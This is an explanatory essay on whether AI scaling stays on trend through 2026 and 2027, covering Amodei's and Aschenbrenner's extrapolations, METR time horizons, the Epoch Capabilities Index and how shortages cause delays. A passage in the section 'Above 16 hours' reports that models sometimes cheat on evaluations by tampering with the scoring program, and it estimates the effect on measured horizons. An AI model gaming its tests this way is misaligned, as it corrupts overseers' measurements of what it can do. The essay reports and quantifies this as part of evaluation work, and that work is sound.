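# Will AI scaling stay on trend through 2026 and 2027, and could a shortage of compute delay it?

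## What is the straight-line extrapolation, and why did it point to 2026 or 2027?

Straight-line extrapolation forecasts progress in artificial intelligence (AI) by assuming that past growth will continue at the same rate. For example, if the computing power used to train new models has grown by about the same percentage every year, the forecaster assumes it will keep doing so for a few more years. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, applied this method to AI ability as a whole in a November 2024 interview, transcribed in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, and arrived at human-level or better AI by 2026 or 2027.

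He estimated that models had worked at the level of a high-school student two years earlier and an undergraduate one year earlier, and that by late 2024 they were starting to reach PhD level. Models were also gaining abilities they had lacked, such as generating images and operating a computer. He said that anyone who extrapolated this rate of progress by eye would arrive at 2026 or 2027. He called the exercise "totally unscientific" and complained that people would quote the date without his caveats.

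The extrapolation came with substantial caveats. Training data could run out. Companies might fail to build clusters, the huge groups of chips that train models, as large as they wanted. A disaster in Taiwan could cut the supply of GPUs, the chips used in those clusters. Amodei said that he did not fully believe the straight line. He thought a "mild delay" was most likely, without saying how long, though he also thought powerful AI could arrive on schedule. He allowed for a shrinking number of "worlds" in which it does not arrive in a hundred years. He disliked the name "scaling laws" for the observed link between a model's performance and its size, data and computing power. He considered these, like Moore's law about how fast computer chips improve, to be "empirical regularities" rather than laws of the universe. He would bet that they will continue, but he was not certain.

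Read literally, an extrapolation of one school grade a year puts AI two grades above the start of PhD level in 2026 and three above it in 2027, but schools have no names for grades that high.

Elsewhere in the interview, Amodei cited scores on SWE-bench, a test made of real software-engineering tasks. The best score had risen from 3 or 4% at the start of 2024 to about 50% ten months later, and he guessed that it would reach about 90% within another year. He also pointed out that progress on the test would have to slow soon, because nobody can score above 100%. At the 2024 pace, a straight line would have passed 100% before the end of 2025. Test percentages are therefore poorly suited to extrapolation, and forecasters prefer quantities that have no built-in ceiling and grow exponentially.

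### Why steady growth looks straight

Suppose that a quantity multiplies by about 3.2 every year, starting from 1.

| Year | Quantity | Rise during the year | Base-10 logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 32 | 22 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 100 | 68 | 2.0 |

On an ordinary chart, the quantity curves upwards ever more steeply because each year's increase is much larger than the last. A logarithmic chart gives every multiplication by ten the same height, so the same data form a straight line that rises by half that height each year. In symbols, a quantity that starts at Q₀ and multiplies by g every year reaches Q₀ × gᵗ after t years. Its logarithm is log Q₀ + t × log g, which is the equation of a line with slope log g.

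Forecasters call a factor of ten an order of magnitude, or OOM. The quantity in the table grows by 0.5 OOM a year. Extending the line means assuming that the growth rate stays constant. This is a stronger assumption than it looks, because the last year of the table adds about thirty times as much as the first.

### Counting the OOMs to 2027

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, had arrived at the same year five months before Amodei's interview, and he showed his calculation. *From GPT-4 to AGI*, an essay in his June 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, claimed that by 2027 models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He wrote that accepting this only required believing in "straight lines on a graph". By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, he meant a system that could fully automate such a job.

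Aschenbrenner started from training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train one model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these figures, estimated roughly 4 × 10²¹ operations for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 in 2023. Aschenbrenner took the increase as 3,000- to 10,000-fold, or 3.5 to 4 OOMs in four years. That was unusually fast, because GPT-3 had jumped from a small experiment to a whole data centre. Over the previous 15 years, the compute used to train leading models had grown by about 0.5 OOM a year, the rate in the table above, and he expected that longer trend to continue.

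Better algorithms add to the gains from more computing power. If researchers find a way to reach the same performance with a tenth of the operations, their existing computers can do the work of ten times as many. Aschenbrenner counted this tenfold gain as 1 OOM of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. In image recognition, the field with the best public data, the gain was about 0.5 OOM a year between 2012 and 2021. Epoch AI estimated a similar rate for language models, but with wider error bars because the leading companies had stopped publishing their methods.

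| OOMs of effective compute | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to end of 2027, four years on trend | GPT-4 to end of 2027, Aschenbrenner's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5–4 | 2 | 2–3 |
| Algorithms | 1–2 | 2 | 1–3 |
| Total | 4.5–6 | 4 | 3–6, best guess about 5 |

Growth of 0.5 OOMs a year from compute and 0.5 from algorithms adds up to 4 OOMs over four years, a factor of 10,000. His best guess was 5 OOMs, a factor of 100,000. He expected 2 of those from algorithms, which leaves 3 for compute. He called 3 OOMs of compute plausible and tied it to a cluster costing $100 billion or more, whereas he called 2 OOMs "very likely". His best guess is therefore somewhat above the trend lines he asked readers to trust, partly because the period from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to December 2027 is closer to five years than four. To illustrate a factor of 100,000, he supposed that GPT-4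 took three months to train. Three months is about 130,000 minutes, so a leading laboratory in 2027 could train a model of the same quality in about a minute.

About five orders of magnitude separated GPT-2, which struggled to count to five, from GPT-4, which outscored most high-school students on their exams. The inference is that another five should produce a similar improvement.

Aschenbrenner also expected progress from "unhobbling", his term for changes that let people get more out of a model whose training is largely complete. Developers can train it further on human feedback, have it work through a problem step by step before answering, or give it tools such as a web browser. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-4 on tasks that require independent action. The raw model completed 5%, the version OpenAI released completed 20%, and the best later combination of extra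 training and tools reached nearly 40%. Aschenbrenner admitted that he could not put such gains on the same scale as the rest, and he left them out of the total. They still matter a great deal to his conclusion, because he expected them to turn a chatbot into an agent, a program that can complete a project on its own.

Much of the expected gain was to come from inference, which means running a trained model to answer questions or do tasks. A model can use more or less compute on a single problem. Aschenbrenner estimated that a model in 2024 could think coherently for a few hundred tokens (word fragments), which he equated with a few minutes of human thought. Millions of tokens would correspond to months. He thought a modest amount of extra training might let models think coherently for that long. He also acknowledged that progress could fall short, because unhobbling might produce only expert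 chatbots, internet text might run out, or the decade-long trends might break.

### A unit for capability

Neither forecast had a unit for ability itself. METR supplied one in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as how long people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though it may finish them in minutes. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, but people often misread it as how long a model can run unattended.

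METR's researchers timed people with the relevant expertise on each task, then ran the models on the same tasks. For each model they fitted a curve, p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The model's horizon, h, is the task length, in human time, at which it succeeds half the time, since p is one half when t equals h. They then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of h against the models' release dates. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) reports that the original study covered 28 models and 170 tasks, and that the line accounted for 98% of the variation. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024.

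A close fit to past data does not show that the trend will continue. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* proposes an S-shaped curve for the same points, and the lower part of an S looks almost the same as steady exponential growth. Even if growth stays exponential, the forecast depends on the doubling time. In the spring of 2025, the best models had a horizon of around 110 minutes. A working month of 167 hours is about 91 times longer, or six and a half doublings. That would take just under four years at seven months per doubling, or a little over two years at four months per doubling.

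### Inputs, measured capability and arrival

People who say AI is "on trend" may be referring to inputs (the compute and money that companies put into models), measured capability (performance on a test, in points or hours), or the arrival of powerful AI. Extrapolating the capability trend can give a date for that arrival only after someone decides what level of measured capability counts as powerful AI.

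Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024, described the event in some detail. Powerful AI is a model with these properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, from biology and mathematics to writing, so that it can prove unsolved theorems or write difficult software from scratch.
- It has every channel open to a person who works remotely, including video, mouse and keyboard, and the internet, and uses them more skilfully than the most capable people.
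- It can take on a task of hours, days or weeks and carry it out alone, asking for clarification as a good employee would.
- It has no body, but can operate laboratory equipment and robots through a computer.
- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work separately or join forces on one problem.

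Amodei summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it could come as early as 2026, though it could also take much longer. He repeated the definition word for word in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that by then he thought such systems might appear in as little as one to two years, which moves the early end of his range to 2027.

This is a much higher bar than Aschenbrenner's, although both forecasts point to the same year. An AI that could fully replace an AI engineer would meet the bar in *From GPT-4 to AGI* but might still fall well short of a Nobel laureate in biology. That was enough for Aschenbrenner because he expected automated AI researchers to solve the remaining problems quickly.

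Amodei acknowledged that inputs could stay on trend without producing powerful AI. He estimated that clusters in late 2024 cost around $1 billion, within a factor of three, and expected them to cost a few billion in 2025 and more than $10 billion in 2026, with plans for $100 billion clusters by 2027. He thought companies would build all of this. But he said $100 billion might still not be enough, and the field would then need either more scale or a more efficient way to use it.

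Even if measured capability stays on trend, the trend alone doesn't determine when powerful AI will arrive. Two forecasters could agree on every point on METR's chart and on the seven-month doubling time, but one might think powerful AI needs a horizon of a working month and the other a working year of 2,000 hours. A year is twelve times a month, or 3.6 doublings, so their dates would be 25 months apart. *Machines of Loving Grace* gives no basis for choosing between these thresholds, and under either one, a model that fails half of its tasks of that length is a doubtful match for "a good employee". *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) calculates when METR's line crosses a working day, week, month and year. It presents these dates as extrapolations that hold if the trend does, not as forecasts of AI replacing existing software products.

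*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends comparing the growth of compute, benchmark results and task horizons, and placing more confidence in a forecast when they agree. Such agreement is good evidence that progress is continuing, but it has little bearing on how far AI is from matching a Nobel laureate.

### Are school grades a scale?

Critics soon objected to the comparison with school grades. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, wrote that GPT-4 was nothing like a smart high-school student. Unlike most teenagers, it could turn a grocery list into iambic pentameter, and it would also invent court cases for a legal brief. He argued that putting people and models on a single axis hides such differences. The forecast depends on that axis, because "one more jump of the same size" means nothing unless the earlier jumps had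 a size. Several of his examples, such as failures at arithmetic with long numbers, concern models of 2024 and are out of date, but his objection to the axis does not depend on them. He also noted that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the thesis.

Aschenbrenner had already conceded part of this, calling the comparison with human intelligence "difficult and flawed" but still informative. *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), the book-length version, labels two of the charts that split progress into its sources "Rough illustration". In the chart that compares models to school grades, the vertical axis shows effective compute, which can at least be estimated, but the labels "preschooler" and "smart high schooler" beside it are his own judgement.

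The best reply is that the argument doesn't need the grades. METR's time horizon compares very different tasks by how long they take a person, which *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calls a "common currency", so the size of each step can be measured. Growth on this scale has been regular since 2019, which would be unlikely if the impression of steady progress had come only from flattering labels. But the tasks cover a narrow range of work. The same paper points out that a computer could score all of them automatically, which favours the kind of work that models learn best. It also notes that horizons at 80% success are much shorter than those at 50%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical re-analysis of METR's data, describes the horizon as a precise measure of skill at software tasks, but one tied to a single suite of 228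 tasks.

That seems enough to defend the claim that AI's ability in software has grown at a steady rate. It supports Amodei's date much less, because most of the fields in his definition are outside the suite, and we still have no unit for measuring the distance from "starting to get to PhD level" to a Nobel laureate in biology.

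## What separates a mild delay from a fundamental blocker?

If a chip shortage stops progress for a year, powerful AI arrives a year late, but if larger models stop improving, it may never arrive by the present route. Dario Amodei drew this distinction in 2023, before he offered his dates for powerful AI. In *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked what would explain it if scaling levelled off before human level, and Amodei separated "some problem with the fundamental theory" from "some practical issue".

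The practical issues were a lack of data and a lack of compute, though he would not have bet on either. If compute ran short, companies would use everything available, find that it was not enough, and make slow progress from then on.

One fundamental blocker could be the wrong architecture. Today's language models are transformers, which can use words from far back in a text better than older recurrent networks can. With a recurrent network "the slope would be different", he said, though it might still reach the same point. If no architecture helped, he would blame the training objective. Language models learn by predicting the next word, and their score depends mostly on the words with the most uncertainty. Expert programming may depend on a few rare words, whose effect on the score could be lost in noise.

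Even then, he thought developers could turn to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for doing a task well. This would slow them down, because people have to design the reward, whereas in next-word prediction the text itself supplies the correct answers. So a flaw in the theory could also merely delay progress, if researchers found another method in time.

In the 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Amodei again listed data and compute as possible limits, and added that models might stop getting better for a reason nobody understands. Researchers might then need a new architecture or a new way to optimise the network. He recalled earlier models whose progress seemed to level off because of numerical instability, until someone found the fix. He had seen no sign of such a stall at the time. If one came, it would be hard to tell whether it was a delay or a fundamental blocker until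 someone fixed it.

### Three shapes and their delays

Whatever the cause, growth can depart from a trend in three ways. It can pause and then resume at the old rate, continue on a lower slope, or reach a ceiling and stop.

Suppose that capability grows by g points a year on some index and that the target is D points away. On trend, it arrives after D/g years. A pause that begins before then adds its own length, however far away the target is. If the rate falls to g′ and stays there, the journey takes D/g′ years, so

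delay = D × (1/g′ − 1/g).

If AI capability has a ceiling below the target level, AI will never reach the target, but a ceiling above it may not delay progress to the target. Amodei's "strong instinct" in 2024 was that there is no ceiling below human level. Above that level, he expected the ceiling to vary by field. Speech recognition has little room left to improve, because there is only so much to hear in a recording, but he thought biology had a great deal.

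The table assumes an index that rises by 15 points a year. The targets are illustrative, since nobody knows how many points separate current models from powerful AI.

| Departure from trend | Target 10 points away | Target 30 points away |
|---|---|---|
| None | arrives in 8 months | arrives in 2 years |
| Pause of one year | 1 year late | 1 year late |
| Rate halves to 7.5 | 8 months late | 2 years late |
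| Rate falls to 1.5 | 6 years late | 18 years late |
| Ceiling 20 points up | on time | never |

Halving the rate of progress doubles the time left to reach a goal, so the delay is mild for a near goal and severe for a far one. A target 100 points away would be reached almost seven years later.

Many shortages would combine a pause with a lower slope, because growth would slow for a while and then recover. If growth drops from its trend rate g to g′ for T years and then returns to g, the delay is T × (1 − g′/g) for any target reached after the slow period. For example, two years at half the trend rate would cause a one-year delay. If growth after the shortage is faster than the old trend, the delay shrinks.

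### Telling the cases apart

A chart of capability against time can show that growth has slowed, but not why. Suppose the index gains 15 points for every order of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute, and effective compute grows by 1 OOM a year, the sum of Aschenbrenner's two trend lines. Progress would fall to 7.5 points a year if a shortage cut the growth of effective compute to half an OOM a year, or if compute kept growing at the same rate but each OOM added only 7.5 points. Telling these causes apart requires a chart of capability against effective compute. In a shortage, new models stay on the old trend line but advance along it more slowly, whereas if each OOM adds fewer points, they fall below the line.

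This test is the most informative, but it can mislead. Amodei told Patel that a model's average error at predicting words is sometimes predictable to several significant figures, while the arrival of a particular skill, such as arithmetic, is very hard to predict. He compared this to knowing the average weather but not the weather on a given day. The error could therefore keep falling as predicted while the abilities people want arrive late. One disappointing model may also just have a fault like the numerical instability he described.

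Another test is whether money or time would remove the cause. A manufacturer can rebuild a factory, and a utility can connect a data centre that has waited years for power. A problem with the training objective could be a fundamental blocker, because spending more on chips would not change which words the objective rewards.

It also matters whether one input can substitute for another. Amodei compared training to a chemical reaction with three ingredients: larger networks, longer training and more data. If developers increase only one, the others run out and the reaction stops. That suggests little room for substitution, but he also expected companies to get around a shortage of text by having models generate more of it, in effect turning compute into data. He cited as a precedent AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that went from no ability at Go to above human level by playing against itself.

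Better algorithms can also make up for missing chips. In the example above, algorithms contribute half of the yearly OOM, so if training compute stopped growing, the index would rise more slowly, by 7.5 points a year, rather than level off. That estimate is probably optimistic, because researchers also need chips to test new algorithms.

By these tests, the loss of GPU production that Amodei worried about would delay scaling rather than fundamentally block it. Manufacturers could replace the factories, better algorithms could make up part of the gap, and a given amount of compute would improve models as much as before. None of this limits how long the delay might last.

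### A physical limit: processor clock speeds

For decades, chipmakers made processors faster by shrinking their transistors. Robert Dennard and his colleagues explained in 1974 why this worked. The power a chip uses is roughly C × V² × F, where C is the capacitance it switches, V the voltage and F the clock frequency. If every length shrinks to 0.7 of its old value, capacitance and voltage also fall to 0.7, while the clock can run about 1.4 times as fast. Each transistor then uses about half the power and takes up about half the area, so each square millimetre of the chip gives off as much heat as before.

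This pattern, called Dennard scaling, depended on the voltage continuing to fall. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) identifies two limits that stopped it. Designers had difficulty going below about 1 volt, and the insulating layer in each transistor leaked significant current once it was less than seven atoms thick. With the voltage fixed, the same shrinkage raises the heat from each square millimetre by about 40%, even if the clock runs no faster. Clock frequencies stopped rising in 2007. University of North Dakota's *The Power Wall*, a course page that follows Intel's processors over 36 years, attributes this to the practical limit for cooling mass-market chips.

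Spending more money didn't restore the old trend, and the returns to shrinking a transistor had changed. Manufacturers found a partial substitute in putting several processors on one chip. *Power Challenges May End the Multicore Era* describes this as the industry's principal strategy for continued growth, though the title is a warning that heat could limit that strategy too.

The size of the loss depends on the workload. On a single processor, performance improved by about 50% a year in the best period of Dennard scaling. A graph reproduced in a blog post by Cadence, which sells chip-design software, shows the gain then falling to 25%, 12% and finally 3.5% a year. A tenfold improvement takes less than six years at 50% and about 67 years at 3.5%. Performance is still growing, but slowly enough that for most purposes it has reached a limit.

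Extra processors help only if a program can divide its work among them. If 5% of the work has to run in sequence, extra processors can make the program at most 20 times faster. Neural network training can be divided unusually well. Amodei recalled that the language models of around 2017 trained on one to eight GPUs, whereas by late 2024 companies were using tens of thousands. Aschenbrenner's projection to 2027 extended 15 years of growth in training compute. That growth began in about 2009, after clock speeds had stopped rising, so the hard physical limit on clock speed still left room for training compute to grow rapidly.

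### An economic limit: the speed of airliners

Passenger aircraft are the opposite case, because engineers could have kept making them faster but airlines chose not to fly faster. The Boeing 707 cruised at 525 knots in the 1960s, while airliners in 2009 cruised at about 480 to 510, according to MIT School of Engineering's *Why hasn't commercial air travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?*. Mark Drela, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, said the main reason was fuel economy. Faster flight burns more fuel per passenger-mile, and the large-fan engines that save fuel work best at somewhat lower speeds.

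Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, so faster passenger flight was physically possible. AVweb's *Is Supersonic Just A Loser?* attributes Concorde's retirement to a general downturn and the expected cost of maintaining a 1960s design, although the last aircraft reportedly at least broke even.

Noise also limited aircraft speeds. In 1964, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) exposed Oklahoma City to eight sonic booms a day for six months. The share of residents who said they could live with the booms fell from 91% to 73%, according to Popular Science's *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?* Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and the FAA banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973.

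Economics still looks like the larger cause. Airlines could legally fly Concorde across the Atlantic, yet only British Airways and Air France ever operated it, and both were state-owned when service began. But the two causes are hard to separate, because the ban also shrank the market that might have paid for a better aircraft.

Meanwhile, fuel efficiency, which airlines would pay for, kept improving. IPCC's *Aircraft Historical and Future Developments* puts the gain at 1–2% a year for new aircraft, which compounds to a 1.5- to 2.2-fold improvement over 40 years.

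The trend in speed may yet resume. FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) proposes replacing the ban with a noise limit. Boom Supersonic planned to have its Overture airliner ready by 2029, but its chief executive has admitted that it might be "a year or two later", according to New Atlas' *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core* (2026). By then, there would have been no supersonic passenger service for at least 27 years, and Overture would fly more slowly than Concorde did.

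This exposes a weakness in the test of whether money would remove the cause. Money could have kept airliners getting faster, but not enough people had a reason to spend it. The same would be true of AI if companies could build a $100 billion cluster and it would improve models as the scaling laws predict, but customers would not pay enough for the better model.

### When a shortage lasts too long

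A supply limit could also last so long that it acts as a ceiling. The OECD's *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026) sets out four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* sets out three, in which progress slows, continues or takes off. Both sets of scenarios end in 2030, so they don't distinguish a stall that ends in 2032 from a permanent ceiling.

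The delay formula gives the largest slowdown that still counts as mild. If L is the longest mild delay, D is the distance to the target and g is the old growth rate, the new rate must be at least D/(D + gL) of the old one. With L at three years and g at 15 index points a year, growth can drop to 18% of its old rate if the target is 10 points away, but only to 40% if it is 30 points away and 69% if it is 100 points away. Someone who believes powerful AI is close can therefore call a much larger shortage mild than someone who thinks it is far off.

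A chip shortage raises prices, which gives manufacturers a reason to build factories that could help end it. But if the shortage also slows the improvement of models, it may discourage the investors who would pay for those factories. The pause would then not end by itself, even though every technical obstacle could be removed.

It is clearer to classify a limit by its cause and state its length separately. A 20-year chip shortage and a ceiling on what more compute can achieve would have the same effect on someone's plans for 2027. The difference matters to a company deciding whether to build a chip factory, because new chips would restart progress in a shortage but achieve little under a ceiling. The company could find out which it faces before the shortage ends. If one developer can gather enough scarce chips for a single very large training run, the result will show whether more compute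 still improves models as much as it used to.

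## Have AI capabilities kept to the line through 2026?

Growth in the two broadest measures of AI capability, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), had not slowed by autumn 2026. The time horizon was doubling in less than the seven months METR first reported. But many of the tests behind such measures are now too easy for the best models, so the evidence is weakest for the latest models, which a forecast for 2027 has to start from.

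### Time horizons from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos

METR measures the length of a task by timing human contractors and taking the geometric mean of their successful attempts. It then runs each model on the task six times. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the contractors as professionals in software, machine learning or security, with about five years' experience on average. They start with no knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is two hours' work for a new hire. An employee who knew the code might need much less.

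In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals, but those intervals were wide. GPT-5's estimate rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, although the model had not changed.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
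|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR's January table. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake, and the correction lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20%. The last two values date from after the correction.

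The horizon grew about 200-fold in the 35 months between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, or one doubling every four and a half months. If it had doubled every seven months, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon would have been less than two hours.

Individual estimates are less certain than they appear in the table. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, announced in February 2026, was 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 98 hours. The top of that range is four doublings above the bottom, or 16 months of progress if each doubling takes four months.

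The doubling time also depends on the period measured. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, compared individual years. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, estimated the current rate for the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*.

| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
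| Kwa and colleagues | since 2019 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Greenblatt | 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| Greenblatt | January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| METR, January 2026 | since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| METR, January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| METR, January 2026 | since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | spring 2026 | 4 to 4.5 months | 6 to 8 times |

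The 89-day figure comes from the shortest of METR's three periods, so one or two unusually good models near the end can steepen the fitted line. Four months is probably better to extrapolate from. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimated 4.2 months in May 2026, using METR's 80% horizon.

Re-analysis of METR's data suggests that the growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than their estimated lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the spread between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. METR may also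 have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that might change the doubling time and that ErnestScribbler could not test.

The early part of the trend may also overstate how much the models improved. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* finds that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, but that difficulty rises steadily with length beyond 30 minutes. A modest improvement could therefore raise a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while the next tenfold increase took much more improvement. If so, a constant doubling time since GPT-4 would mean that progress in underlying ability has accelerated.

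The choice of doubling time matters a great deal for 2027. Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, the horizon would reach a working month or a working year at these dates:

| Horizon | 89 days per doubling | 4 months | 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | early 2027 | spring 2027 | early 2028 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | late 2027 | mid-2028 | spring 2030 |

### Above 16 hours

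When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it included a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find where a model's success rate crosses 50%, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. When a model passes most of the long tasks, the crossing point either depends on a few results from the longest tasks or lies beyond the range of the data.

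Cheating by models makes the estimates even less reliable. A model may, for instance, tamper with the scoring program instead of doing the task. METR uses software to look for such runs, and several people then review them and decide the score. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR treated these runs, and METR said the figures it published for that model in June 2026 were not robust.

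By a rough calculation, counting cheated runs as failures could cut a model's time horizon by a factor of 2.7, or nearly six months of progress if horizons double every four months. The calculation uses GPT-5's results on the older set of tasks, where its horizon was 137 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, to estimate how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose another model's success rate falls just as steeply, and that it passes 60% of its runs at some task length but cheats in a third of those passes. Counting the cheats as failures lowers its success rate at that length to 40%. The horizon shrinks by a factor of 2.7 if the whole success curve shifts to match.

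METR has since added longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents METR's new evaluations of public models. Its full title includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. The models did worse on new tasks that call for judgement.

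### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI depends less on any single set of tasks. Epoch AI gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, then chooses the values that best fit the published scores. A model's expected score is σ(a × (C − D)), where σ is the same S-shaped function as in METR's curve. Epoch can therefore place a new model on the scale using only hard tests, including ones on which older models scored close to zero. The size of an ECI point is arbitrary.

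The best score on Epoch AI's index rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 9, then 12, then 16 points a year. Epoch AI's own fits, which use many more models, give about 15 points a year after April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before, and 14 points a year between September 2024 and September 2026. In November, OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, only matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the index, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (*AI #195*).

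So the public frontier was on trend, but progress appears faster in Anthropic's internal data. METR's staff worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and examined Anthropic's own version of the index, the AECI, which includes unreleased models. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the AECI rose about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. The second rate is 1.9 times the first (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), though this ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about the difficulty of the questions.

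Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR itself listed reasons for doubt. The AECI covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. A sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) complained that the report "is missing too much".

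Epoch's steady line and Anthropic's steeper one could both be right. A company that is gaining on its rivals improves faster than the frontier does, and Epoch cannot test models that are available only inside the company. Zvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could suggest a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no change in the rate before or after, but he thinks the unreleased models rule out that reading.

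The remaining 30 points would take two more years if the jump is over and progress has returned to the old rate, or one year if the steeper slope continues.

### Saturated tests and old forecasts

GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions. Aschenbrenner wrote in June 2024 that models would probably solve it within a generation or two, when Claude 3 Opus scored 60%. By May 2026, GPT-5 had scored 88.4% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 94.3%, according to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026).

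The ceiling at 100% accounts for much of the apparent slowdown in those scores, from a gain of 28 points to a gain of 6. On the S-shaped curve that Epoch uses, the 6-point gain represents about half as much added capability as the 28-point gain. Near the ceiling, a few faulty questions can also shift a score by more than the gap between two models. A saturated test therefore cannot show whether progress has slowed, continued or sped up, so researchers have to replace it with a harder one.

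SWE-bench had the same problem, which makes it harder to judge Amodei's guess that the best score would reach about 90% by around November 2025. Aaron Staley noted in *tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread started by tdo (2025), that the best score was 75% in August 2025. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 that November, so the score had risen as Amodei expected but was about nine points below his guess.

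In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, the 500-problem version that companies usually report. OpenAI checked 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, so a model that simply wrote correct code might have struggled to score much above 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which would help them pass even the faulty tests. A score of 90% in November 2025 would therefore have fulfilled the forecast but been weak evidence of how well a model could program.

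Aschenbrenner's predictions in *Situational Awareness* have held up better. Dubach checked them up to May 2026 and found that most of those about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course. The most impressive was that models would improve greatly by thinking for longer during inference. OpenAI released o1, which works that way, about four months after the essay appeared. His political predictions did badly. The US government had not merged the leading laboratories into a national project, and it had loosened export controls on chips when he expected it to tighten them. The essay also looks better on Dubach's scorecard because its central claim, that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2027, could not yet be judged.

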